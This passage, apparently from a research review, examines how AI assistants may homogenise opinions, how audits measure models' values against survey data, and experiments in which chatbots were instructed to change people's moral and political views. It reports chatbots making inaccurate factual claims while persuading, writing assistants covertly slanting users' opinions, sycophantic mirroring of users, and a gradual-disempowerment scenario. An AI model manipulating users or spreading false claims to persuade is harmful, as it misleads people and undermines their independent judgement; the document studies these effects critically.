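Qiu and colleagues next replaced the equations with 100 people simulated by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They started with opinions on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model, which presented itself as an expert but whose only information was the group's beliefs. The group converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from one extreme view to the other.

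The convergence is unsurprising, since the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from any other source. But the equations don't predict the group's shift to an extreme. On one topic, opinions began balanced around 0.5, and repeated averaging would have kept them there. Something in how this language model summarises or revises opinions probably pushed the group to one side. Human groups may not behave the same way.

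For evidence about real people, the team used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and focused on the 2.5 per cent most related to morality, politics or religion. They counted diversity as high if two concepts picked at random tended to lie on distant branches.

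If the feedback loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model. The researchers suggest that users may have divided their tasks differently between the two, though they doubt this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

A second test used the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A newer version has learned from more recent human data, so if the lock-in hypothesis is right, the trend in diversity should turn downwards at the switch. On the main measure, it did at all three switches the team could study. Other measures mostly agreed, but results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch were mixed, and one measure showed the opposite. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates,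 but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance.

The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and it may be even weaker as evidence about values. People can mention abortion in a message without saying what they think about it. A new version may also be better at some tasks than others, so people may ask it different questions even though their opinions haven't changed. To separate these explanations, a company could give an update to a random half of its users and follow both halves.

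In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) explain why cleaner training data would not break such a loop. Even if a developer removes all machine-written text, the people who wrote the rest may have taken advice from earlier models, and their writing would carry that influence back into training. The two researchers do not think convergence is inevitable, and expect it to depend on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how often people act on the advice, and how far each assistant adapts to its user.

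### Shared and personalised writing assistants

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the effect of AI assistants adapting to their users. The model covers writing style, such as word choice and sentence structure, but not what people write about. Experimenters have measured convergence in real writing, while Thejaswi and colleagues use their model to examine which arrangement of assistants would cause it.

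Each author has a preferred style and is drawn towards the assistant's style with a strength *c* between 0 and 1. The authors compare a shared assistant that never changes, a shared assistant retrained on everyone's writing, and personal assistants, each retrained on a mixture of its own user's writing and everyone's. If *r* is the share of that mixture that comes from the assistant's own user, two people end up with (1 − *c*)/(1 − *rc*) of the difference between their preferred styles. For either shared assistant the fraction is simply 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.8:

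| Assistant | Share of the original difference that remains |
|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 20% |
| Shared, retrained on everyone's writing | 20% |
| Personal, half of the retraining text from its own user | 33% |
| Personal, all of the retraining text from its own user | 100% |

Retraining a shared assistant moves the common style towards what its users prefer, but when everyone conforms equally, it does not bring their styles closer together. In simulations of 100 authors who conformed to different degrees, final diversity was three times as high when each personal assistant learned only from its own user (0.171) as when the assistants learned only from the whole group (0.057).

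Thejaswi and colleagues then let the authors in their model choose how much to conform to a fixed shared assistant. Conforming makes an author easier to read, but it also makes everyone else's writing less distinctive by comparison, and the author has no reason to consider that effect. If each author gives a weight of 1.5 to being easy to read, and 1 each to standing out and keeping their own style, everyone moves a third of the way towards the assistant's style, although all of them would be better off if nobody moved. Marta's choir had a similar problem, because five singers each made a choice they approved of and the other 19 lost the choir. If nobody values distinctive writing, convergence in the model is simply a gain in clarity.

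This model does not show that personalisation protects people's values, because it fixes each author's preferred style, so an assistant that returns people to their own past can do no harm. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, where people need to change, the same feature causes the lag. A personal assistant may keep Marta different from her neighbours by keeping her similar to her former self. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a chatbot replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, however, the small ones lock in less easily. With one person and one chatbot, the product of the trust weights alone has to exceed 1, so at least one must trust the other more than itself.

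### Culture that depends less on people

In all the models so far, assistants learn from their users. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' extensions, assistants also learn from each other. If they learn much faster from each other than from their users, their pictures of two people who have never met converge, and each assistant's picture of its own user never fully matches that person.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario they call *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. They argue that stories, customs and ideals have always depended on people who found them worth adopting, could live by them and passed them on. This kept culture roughly in line with human interests, even though nobody was in charge of it. If AI systems come to do much of the creating, selecting and passing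 on, a story, custom or ideal could spread without being good for people, or even appealing to many of them.

The argument identifies human participation as a safeguard that is easy to overlook, but it was never a guarantee. People practised foot-binding and duelling for centuries. The argument's importance therefore depends on how much worse things would become without human participation, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate. They also note that culture shapes preferences, so people's contentment with their culture would be poor evidence that it had not drifted.

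Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. Their response depends on what people believe AI is doing as much as on what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries, rather than the steady slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

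The lock-in model suggests how much such resistance could matter. With 100 people, a chatbot and both trust weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44 and the group locks in. If a scandal then permanently halves people's trust in the chatbot, the product falls to 0.72. The accumulated false confidence fades, and new observations gradually correct the estimate. But this works only if people still make observations of their own. If they have come to learn about the world mainly through the chatbot, they will have little other evidence to rely on when they lose trust in it.

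## Whose values AI systems express

In the models of populations that share an assistant, the outcome depended heavily on the values the developer had given it. The researchers chose those values, but anyone can measure a real assistant's values by asking it questions and recording the answers.

### How an audit works

Researchers ask a language model questions that have no correct answer and compare its answers with those of a group of people. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and co-workers introduced the usual way of scoring this comparison. Many later audits take both the questions and the human answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of moral, social and political values. Its latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions, with more than a thousand respondents in each.

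One item in the World Values Survey (2023) asks whether greater respect for authority in future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent wouldn't mind. In the survey's data file for Japan, 1,342 people answered it. Suppose two models answer the same question a thousand times each.

| | Good thing (1) | Don't mind (2) | Bad thing (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Japan | 2% | 17% | 81% | 2.79 |
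| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Model B | 10% | 0% | 90% | 2.80 |

Model B's averages match Japan's almost perfectly. But it gives the rarest Japanese answer five times as often as Japanese respondents do, and it never gives the answer that one in six of them chose.

Researchers often compare the spreads using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one spread into the other. For Model A, 17 per cent of the answers have to move one place and 2 per cent two places, which adds up to 0.21. Dividing this by two, the number of places between the ends of the scale, gives 0.10. Model B's distance is 0.08, so it is hardly better than a model that always gives the same answer.

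Averages are even more misleading where opinion is polarised. If half a country chooses each extreme, a model that always picks the middle matches the average exactly but agrees with nobody. A model that always gives the same answer can't match the spread of opinion in a divided public. If 62 per cent of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always says yes is off by 38 percentage points, and one that always says no is off by 62.

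### Closer to some countries than to others

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' answers with those of people in different countries on 144 questions. Each model stated a percentage for every option, and its score was 1 minus the distance between its percentages and a country's, so 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 against the United States and 0.89 against Chile, but only 0.82 against China and 0.79 against Egypt and Myanmar. These scores are easy to overrate, since Model A would score 0.90 on the Japanese question.

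A model might reflect its users' values better if it were told where they came from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested this on four models with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. The baseline was each model's answer to the plain English question. The researchers then asked in the local language, added a sentence such as "I am from Egypt", told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked it to predict how someone from Egypt would answer. The table shows how much closer each change brought the model's answers to those of people in that country. Negative numbers mean the model's answers moved further away.

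| Change to the question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| User names their country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Model predicts a local person's answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

The baseline gaps were between 0.31 and 0.37, so naming the country closed about a tenth of the gap at most. It changed the answers by 0.15 to 0.17 on the same scale, but most of that change didn't bring them closer to the country's own answers. GPT-5.4 closed about a fifth of its gap when it had to predict the country's answers, so it can estimate a country's opinions better than it reflects them when talking to someone from there. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who mentions being from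 Egypt hasn't asked what most Egyptians think.

The models adjusted their answers best on religion and worst on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China report. Building a model for a region did not guarantee a better match. When Jais, a much smaller model made for Arabic, was asked to predict the answers of Arabic-speaking respondents, its answers became slightly less like theirs, while those of all four general models became more like them.

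The two audits found different effects from using the local language. Liu and colleagues found that switching to it brought models closer to the country in over 82 per cent of their 240 comparisons. In the later audit, by Wedgwood and colleagues, it barely helped overall and made three of the four models slightly worse. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which encourages a model to estimate public opinion, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer.

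### An audit of advice, and a faulty yardstick

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used ten personal dilemmas rather than a questionnaire, which few people ask an assistant to fill in. In one, a woman married six months ago, and her husband and both families now expect her to give up a career she worked hard for. In another, an eldest child has an offer abroad while their ageing parents need help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 replies to versions for ten countries, with and without a sentence naming the country. Two other language models rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

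Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the country figures. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and −0.43 for Japan, the only country with a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata attributes Japan's result to models treating Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of a group-minded society.

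The country gaps are unreliable, because most of the survey items behind them measure something else. The World Values Survey data file gives these labels:

| Item | What the audit uses it for | What the data file says it is |
|---|---|---|
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
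| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in life |

Only the item on religion matches, and it is the benchmark for only two of the ten dilemmas. The audit therefore compares advice about leaving an unhappy marriage with people's opinions on respect for authority. The arithmetic is also doubtful. Japan's figure on Q45 is the maximum, 5.00, which the paper's rescaling would produce only if every respondent had answered "bad thing". The actual answers give about 4.6.

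The ratings of the advice do not depend on these items. They average 3.9 for Nigeria and 3.7 for Japan, so the models gave the two countries fairly similar advice. About nine tenths of the difference between +1.85 and −0.43 comes from the country figures, which average 2.1 for Nigeria and 4.1 for Japan.

The ratings do support the narrower conclusion that the models lean individualist by default and change their advice when they learn where someone is from. Advice on the English dilemmas scored 4.2 when no country was mentioned. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to 3.8, and adding "I am from India" lowered it to about 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. The audit doesn't show whether 3.0 is too individualist for Indians in general, or too collectivist for the particular Indian user asking.

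The raters are another weak point, because they agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58) and their instructions named the user's country, which might have influenced them. The Nigerian version without a country sentence is the same English text as the American one, which allows a rough check on that influence in one case. The replies scored 4.17 and 4.23.

### Why survey answers may mislead

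Language models often agree with both a statement and its opposite, whereas people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Meyer and co-authors that gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on the statements and on their reversed versions were negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among models (+0.61 to +0.81). A model may therefore score high on "tradition" only because it tends to agree with whatever statement it is given.

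The order and labels of the options also affect a model's answers. In one study, an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose option A for 35 per cent of a balanced set of questions and option D for 16 per cent. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question with the options in every order and averaging the results, but this requires more queries.

How researchers draw answers from a model can determine whether those answers look close to a country's or far from them. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Researchers can always take the most probable fragment or, as is more common in everyday use, sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the two methods on 143 questions. When Mistral, a small open model, explained its reasoning before answering, its average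 squared difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling, about the difference between two Western countries. It rose to 0.188 when researchers always took the most probable fragment. That is nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran, which was the largest between any two countries in the comparison.

Mistral's answers, the closest match, were about right one question at a time, but they combined in ways that people's answers don't. People's opinions on different questions are correlated. Those who want a larger role for religion, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each answer correlated with every other and compared the resulting patterns. The patterns for any two countries differed by between 0.64 and 0.95, but Mistral's differed from the American one by 1.62. All four models in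 the study were small and are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but an audit that scores each question separately would miss this defect in any model.

Even when a model answers questions about its values consistently, its answers may reveal little about how it behaves. The review by Didenko and colleagues cites correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the values researchers detect in a model and the model's own ratings of matching actions, and below 0.3 between stated values and choices in a donation task. In the STONIC test, models' questionnaire answers had almost no relation to how they completed everyday situations in free text (a median correlation of 0.04). Someone who wants to know how an assistant will advise a worried daughter should probably look at the advice it gives in such cases.

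### Patterns that survive

These objections are not decisive, because models' answers are not noise. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, one of which was more secular or gave more weight to personal freedom. They varied the topic and the model's role, and for 11 models they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the amount of randomness in the answers.

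The models kept broadly the same order under every change. The English and Russian rankings had a correlation of 0.90 on the scenarios about personal freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, although some models in the middle of the table moved by 9 to 14 places.

The levels changed much more than the order. Across all models, the share of freer or more secular choices was 80 per cent when the model judged someone else's behaviour and 57 per cent when it acted as an agent. So a model will look more liberal if auditors ask its opinion of other people's conduct than if they give it a task to carry out.

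Part of the stability may come from the order of the answer options. Where the researchers could classify the options automatically, the freer or more secular one came second about nine times out of ten, and the main test never swapped the order. A model that consistently chose the second option would therefore look consistently liberal. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are lost. The researchers also didn't reword the scenarios. No people answered them, so the results only compare models with one another.

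*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers queried each model 150,000 times and mapped the models' and respondents' answers onto the ten values of Schwartz's theory. Each model's answers varied around a stable centre. Most models' values were further from those of any country than the two most different countries' values are from each other. Of 21 models that the researchers list, 11 varied less in their answers than the people in any national group do.

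A model that gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly is not much like a population whose members disagree, so the spread of its answers is only loosely comparable to the spread of theirs. Even so, a million people who ask the same model a question will probably hear a narrower range of views than if they asked a million neighbours. Finding out whether they adopt those views requires experiments on users.

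### What Claude expressed to real users

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied real conversations rather than invented questions. They sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each reply, and human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8 per cent of the time.

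The labels included 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23 per cent of the conversations, and transparency in 17 per cent. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply, which is much broader than a priority that guides someone's life. Many of the most common labels, such as clarity and thoroughness, describe good work, and few people of any culture would object to them.

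Which of the more contested values appeared depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up especially often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The phrase "healthy boundaries" favours one view of what relatives owe each other, and someone who thinks a grown daughter should defer to her mother might not consider it neutral.

Claude also tended to mirror the values users expressed. When a user mentioned authenticity, for example, Claude often did too. The values Claude expresses are therefore partly the user's own, at least when the user states them, which happened in fewer than half of the conversations. Claude strongly resisted the user in only 3 per cent of conversations, mostly where the request probably broke Anthropic's usage policy.

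The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether Claude favours one culture over another. A Claude model also did the labelling, and it might miss a bias it shares with the responses it labelled. Using real conversations avoids the problem of artificial questions, but people who write in Hindi may ask about different things from people who write in Russian.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, deals with this by adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. It covers 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. The researchers merged the thousands of labels into 339 and looked for labels that tended to occur together. Four scales, including one from warmth to rigour, accounted for 15 per cent of the variation.

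Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is. The models also differed, with Opus 4.7 more likely to warn of risks unasked and Sonnet 4.6 more likely to praise the user's ideas. These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations, but a user who switches models would encounter them repeatedly.

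### Who puts the values there

Most people who influence a model during training, such as raters, never decide what its values should be. Company staff choose more deliberately when they write a constitution, or a usage policy that determines which requests the model should refuse.

Jeripity Venkata suggests three sources for the individualist default: English-language advice writing, raters from individualist societies, and the emphasis on autonomy in Anthropic's principles for Claude. The audit tested none of them directly, but Claude and GPT-5.4 scored almost equally individualist, which would be surprising if Anthropic's principles were the main cause. Gemini scored about 0.4 points lower than either.

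Anthropic doesn't yet know why Claude's values differ between languages. It suspects that training works less consistently in languages with less data, and that some languages have more of certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. Claude's constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose".

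*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) examines whether written principles change a model's behaviour beyond the training examples. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and then tested them in fictional dilemmas. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

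Written principles can carry over to new situations, but developers can't count on it. In an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey has since written that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments were also about misconduct, where it is fairly clear what the developer wants, so a model could behave perfectly in all of them and still give every user individualist advice.

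### What a model should match

All these audits measure distance from a reference point that the researchers have to choose. Suppose that, in the case of the woman whose husband expects her to give up her career, 70 per cent of people in her country think she should give it up, compared with 40 per cent worldwide.

An assistant that matches the *user* will support her stated wish to keep her career, and it will support her husband just as readily if he asks. This respects what each of them wants now, but it can turn into sycophancy, and it gives neither of them a reason to reconsider.

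If the AI system matches the *country's* values, it will lean towards the household. That may help her, since she has to go on living among those families, but she has already heard their opinion and disagrees with it. A national average also hides the 30 per cent who would take her side.

An assistant could match humanity's spread of views in two ways. It could describe the disagreement in every reply, giving each side space in proportion to its support, or it could vary its advice, telling four women in ten to leave their jobs. The second method would score perfectly in an audit that compares spreads, although each woman's advice would depend on chance. Liu and colleagues treat the average of all countries' answers as a plausible goal, since no model can match every country at once. But a developer who knew the exact average would still have to choose between the two methods.

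The remaining option is a *considered ideal*, such as what people would endorse on reflection or the fair principles that Gabriel hopes people with different beliefs could accept. An assistant built on such an ideal might rightly differ from public opinion, as a good adviser would have in a society that accepted slavery. Surveys can't measure what people would think after reflection, so auditors have nothing to compare the assistant with. Someone has to write the ideal down and defend it.

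Wedgwood and colleagues state that closely matching survey answers does not make a model morally correct, and that the answers are not a social ideal. A developer could also choose different targets for different questions, for instance following the user on private decisions and shared principles where other people could get hurt. The woman's case falls under both, because her decision is private but her husband and their families have a stake in it. Anthropic says it doesn't know what variation between languages its users want, and that deciding how Claude's values should vary would mean weighing the views of the people who speak those languages.

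## Experiments with AI set to change people's minds

Researchers test whether an AI system can change people's minds by telling it which view to promote and measuring how far people move towards that view. The results matter because a political campaign, an advertiser or a government could give an assistant the same instructions. They show how strong the effect can be when someone directs the system, but not what happens in ordinary use, when a person asks for advice and nobody has told the system which side to take.

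### Stricter and more lenient moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to move people's moral judgements in both directions. They gave 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong eight scenarios each, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. For each scenario, participants rated how immoral the act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenarios a third time.

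If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to lower it by mentioning points such as motives and situational pressure. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot had to raise it, for instance by pointing to foreseeable harm or the duties of a role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The chatbot was not allowed to reveal its aim.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
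|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper reports these changes mainly as effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), which divide a change by the spread of the scores. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. The effect size for strictness was 1.58 just after the chat and 2.27 at the follow-up (2.07 in the abstract), and for leniency it was 0.83 and 1.05. These figures sound larger than half a point on a nine-point scale. One likely reason is that grouping ratings by their starting point puts similar scores together, so the spread is small. The paper also says the effect grew over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant in either direction.

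A more serious problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Someone who usually gives nepotism a 6 might give it an 8 on a bad day and will probably rate it lower next time, whoever they talk to in between. The neutral average in the table can't show this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out.

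In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral ratings by starting score. These ratings did not change significantly over the five-minute chat, while the targeted ones did, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, while the targeted ones had stayed roughly where they were. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed. The supplement doesn't report the most useful comparison, which would be the change from the first rating to the last for targeted and neutral ratings with similar starting points.

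The neutral chats were also about other subjects, so they don't show what five minutes of open discussion of the scenario would have done. Thinking harder about the manager and the relative might make anyone's judgement more moderate. If the researchers had chosen the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of the starting score, they could have separated the effect of persuasion from drift and reflection.

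The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker still. The researchers infer it from the fact that participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a persuader while knowing exactly what the persuader is doing. Asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have provided better evidence.

The title also calls these judgements "values", but someone who becomes more lenient towards the manager may have thought of an excuse for him without caring any less about fairness. The team chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had found moderately immoral, which left room for judgements to move in either direction. If participants' values had shifted, one might expect their views on punishment to shift too, but these changed little and inconsistently. The researchers suggest that this was because the chatbot's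 instructions concerned only immorality. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the chatbot changed a particular judgement and not the general priority behind it. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements can do so within minutes, but much weaker evidence of lasting changes in values.

### Elections and policies

Two papers published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, used far larger samples and assigned the direction of persuasion at random. In the *Nature* paper, by Lin, Czarnek and co-authors, chatbots argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain. Participants in both studies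 rated their views from 0 to 100. The table combines the British results with figures for the election study from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

| Country | Participants | Average movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 2,300 | Likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris; likely Harris voters 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
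| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Britain (policy issues) | 76,977 | 9.4 points overall; 15.2 among people who initially disagreed |

The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers tested in the two previous American elections. An average shift of ten points could mean that most people warmed a little to the other side or that a few changed their minds completely, and the two could affect an election very differently.

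Much of the effect faded within a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of it remained in the election study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent remained a month after conversations with the model GPT-4o. That is still a lasting change from a single conversation of about nine minutes, but the fading makes the apparent strengthening of the moral judgements in Hong Kong seem less likely to be real.

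The models persuaded people mostly by making factual claims. In the British experiments, researchers told models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral outlook. The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many commentators have feared most, added less than one point. In the election study, too, chatbots were much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

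Many of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the models to use facts made their claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with the other instructions. In the election study, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

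However, false claims do not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. He also notes that accurate claims can mislead by what they omit, which fact-checking would miss.

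The British team then trained models specifically to persuade. They used records of more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Models that commercial developers had already trained extensively gained less than one point on average. For the open models, the method also reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points, although no one had told the models to be less accurate.

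Changing people was the objective of this experiment, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model it can be a side effect of pursuing high ratings. The equipment was modest enough for a small organisation to copy. With the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information, the researchers estimate an average shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

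Even skilled human persuaders may not match such systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than lay people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Participants in all these experiments were paying attention to the AI, and campaigns usually struggle to get that attention. The British participants talked for seven turns on average, though two would have earned their fee, so they evidently didn't find the conversations a chore. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, while a voter at home can close the window or hear the other side an hour later. Nature Asia points out that participants in the election study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Their views shifted anyway, which makes the result more impressive in one way, but the study doesn't show how people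 would respond to a hidden attempt.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant can promote a view without arguing with the user. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). A third wrote without AI help. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

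People with a one-sided assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue for its side in their writing. Some probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the effect was largest among those who wrote fastest. But the effect persisted among people who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves.

Participants' stated opinions moved less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. When asked whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced, only 10 per cent of people whose views matched the slant disagreed, compared with 30 per cent of those whose views opposed it. The researchers did not record opinions beforehand, because they feared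 that people who had stated a view would then stick to it. They instead asked participants to recall their earlier view, but those recollections were also slightly skewed towards the assistant's side.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a follow-up in March 2026 with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured it. They ended up almost half a point more supportive of testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the suggestions. The information in the arguments therefore can't account for the whole shift.

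Even the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's side. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may differ from other participants in ways that affect the comparison. But the result suggests that reading a suggestion while writing a sentence can be enough to shift someone's view.

For the second experiment, the team measured people's opinions weeks in advance, which solved the problem with the 2023 study. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had the assistant again moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers told some people before writing, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither warning reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views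 on social issues*, about three quarters of participants who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Warnings can work in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when correcting people's misconceptions about economics in a short conversation if they saw it as politically biased. Perhaps people find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a sentence they have partly written themselves. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term effects and were not designed to identify the mechanism. If the explanation is right, a label saying that an assistant may be biased would give users little protection, and developers would have to remove the slant.

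### The welcome case: conspiracy beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15. This surprised researchers who thought that such beliefs met psychological or social needs and that evidence could hardly change them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment, removing possible causes of the effect one at a time.

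Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI system restated the belief in a sentence. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot, and then rated their confidence again. In the first of two studies, 1,290 believers took part in one of several versions.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
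|---|---|
| Standard: the chatbot argues with evidence | 10.9 |
| The chatbot has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot's replies are half as long | 13.8 |
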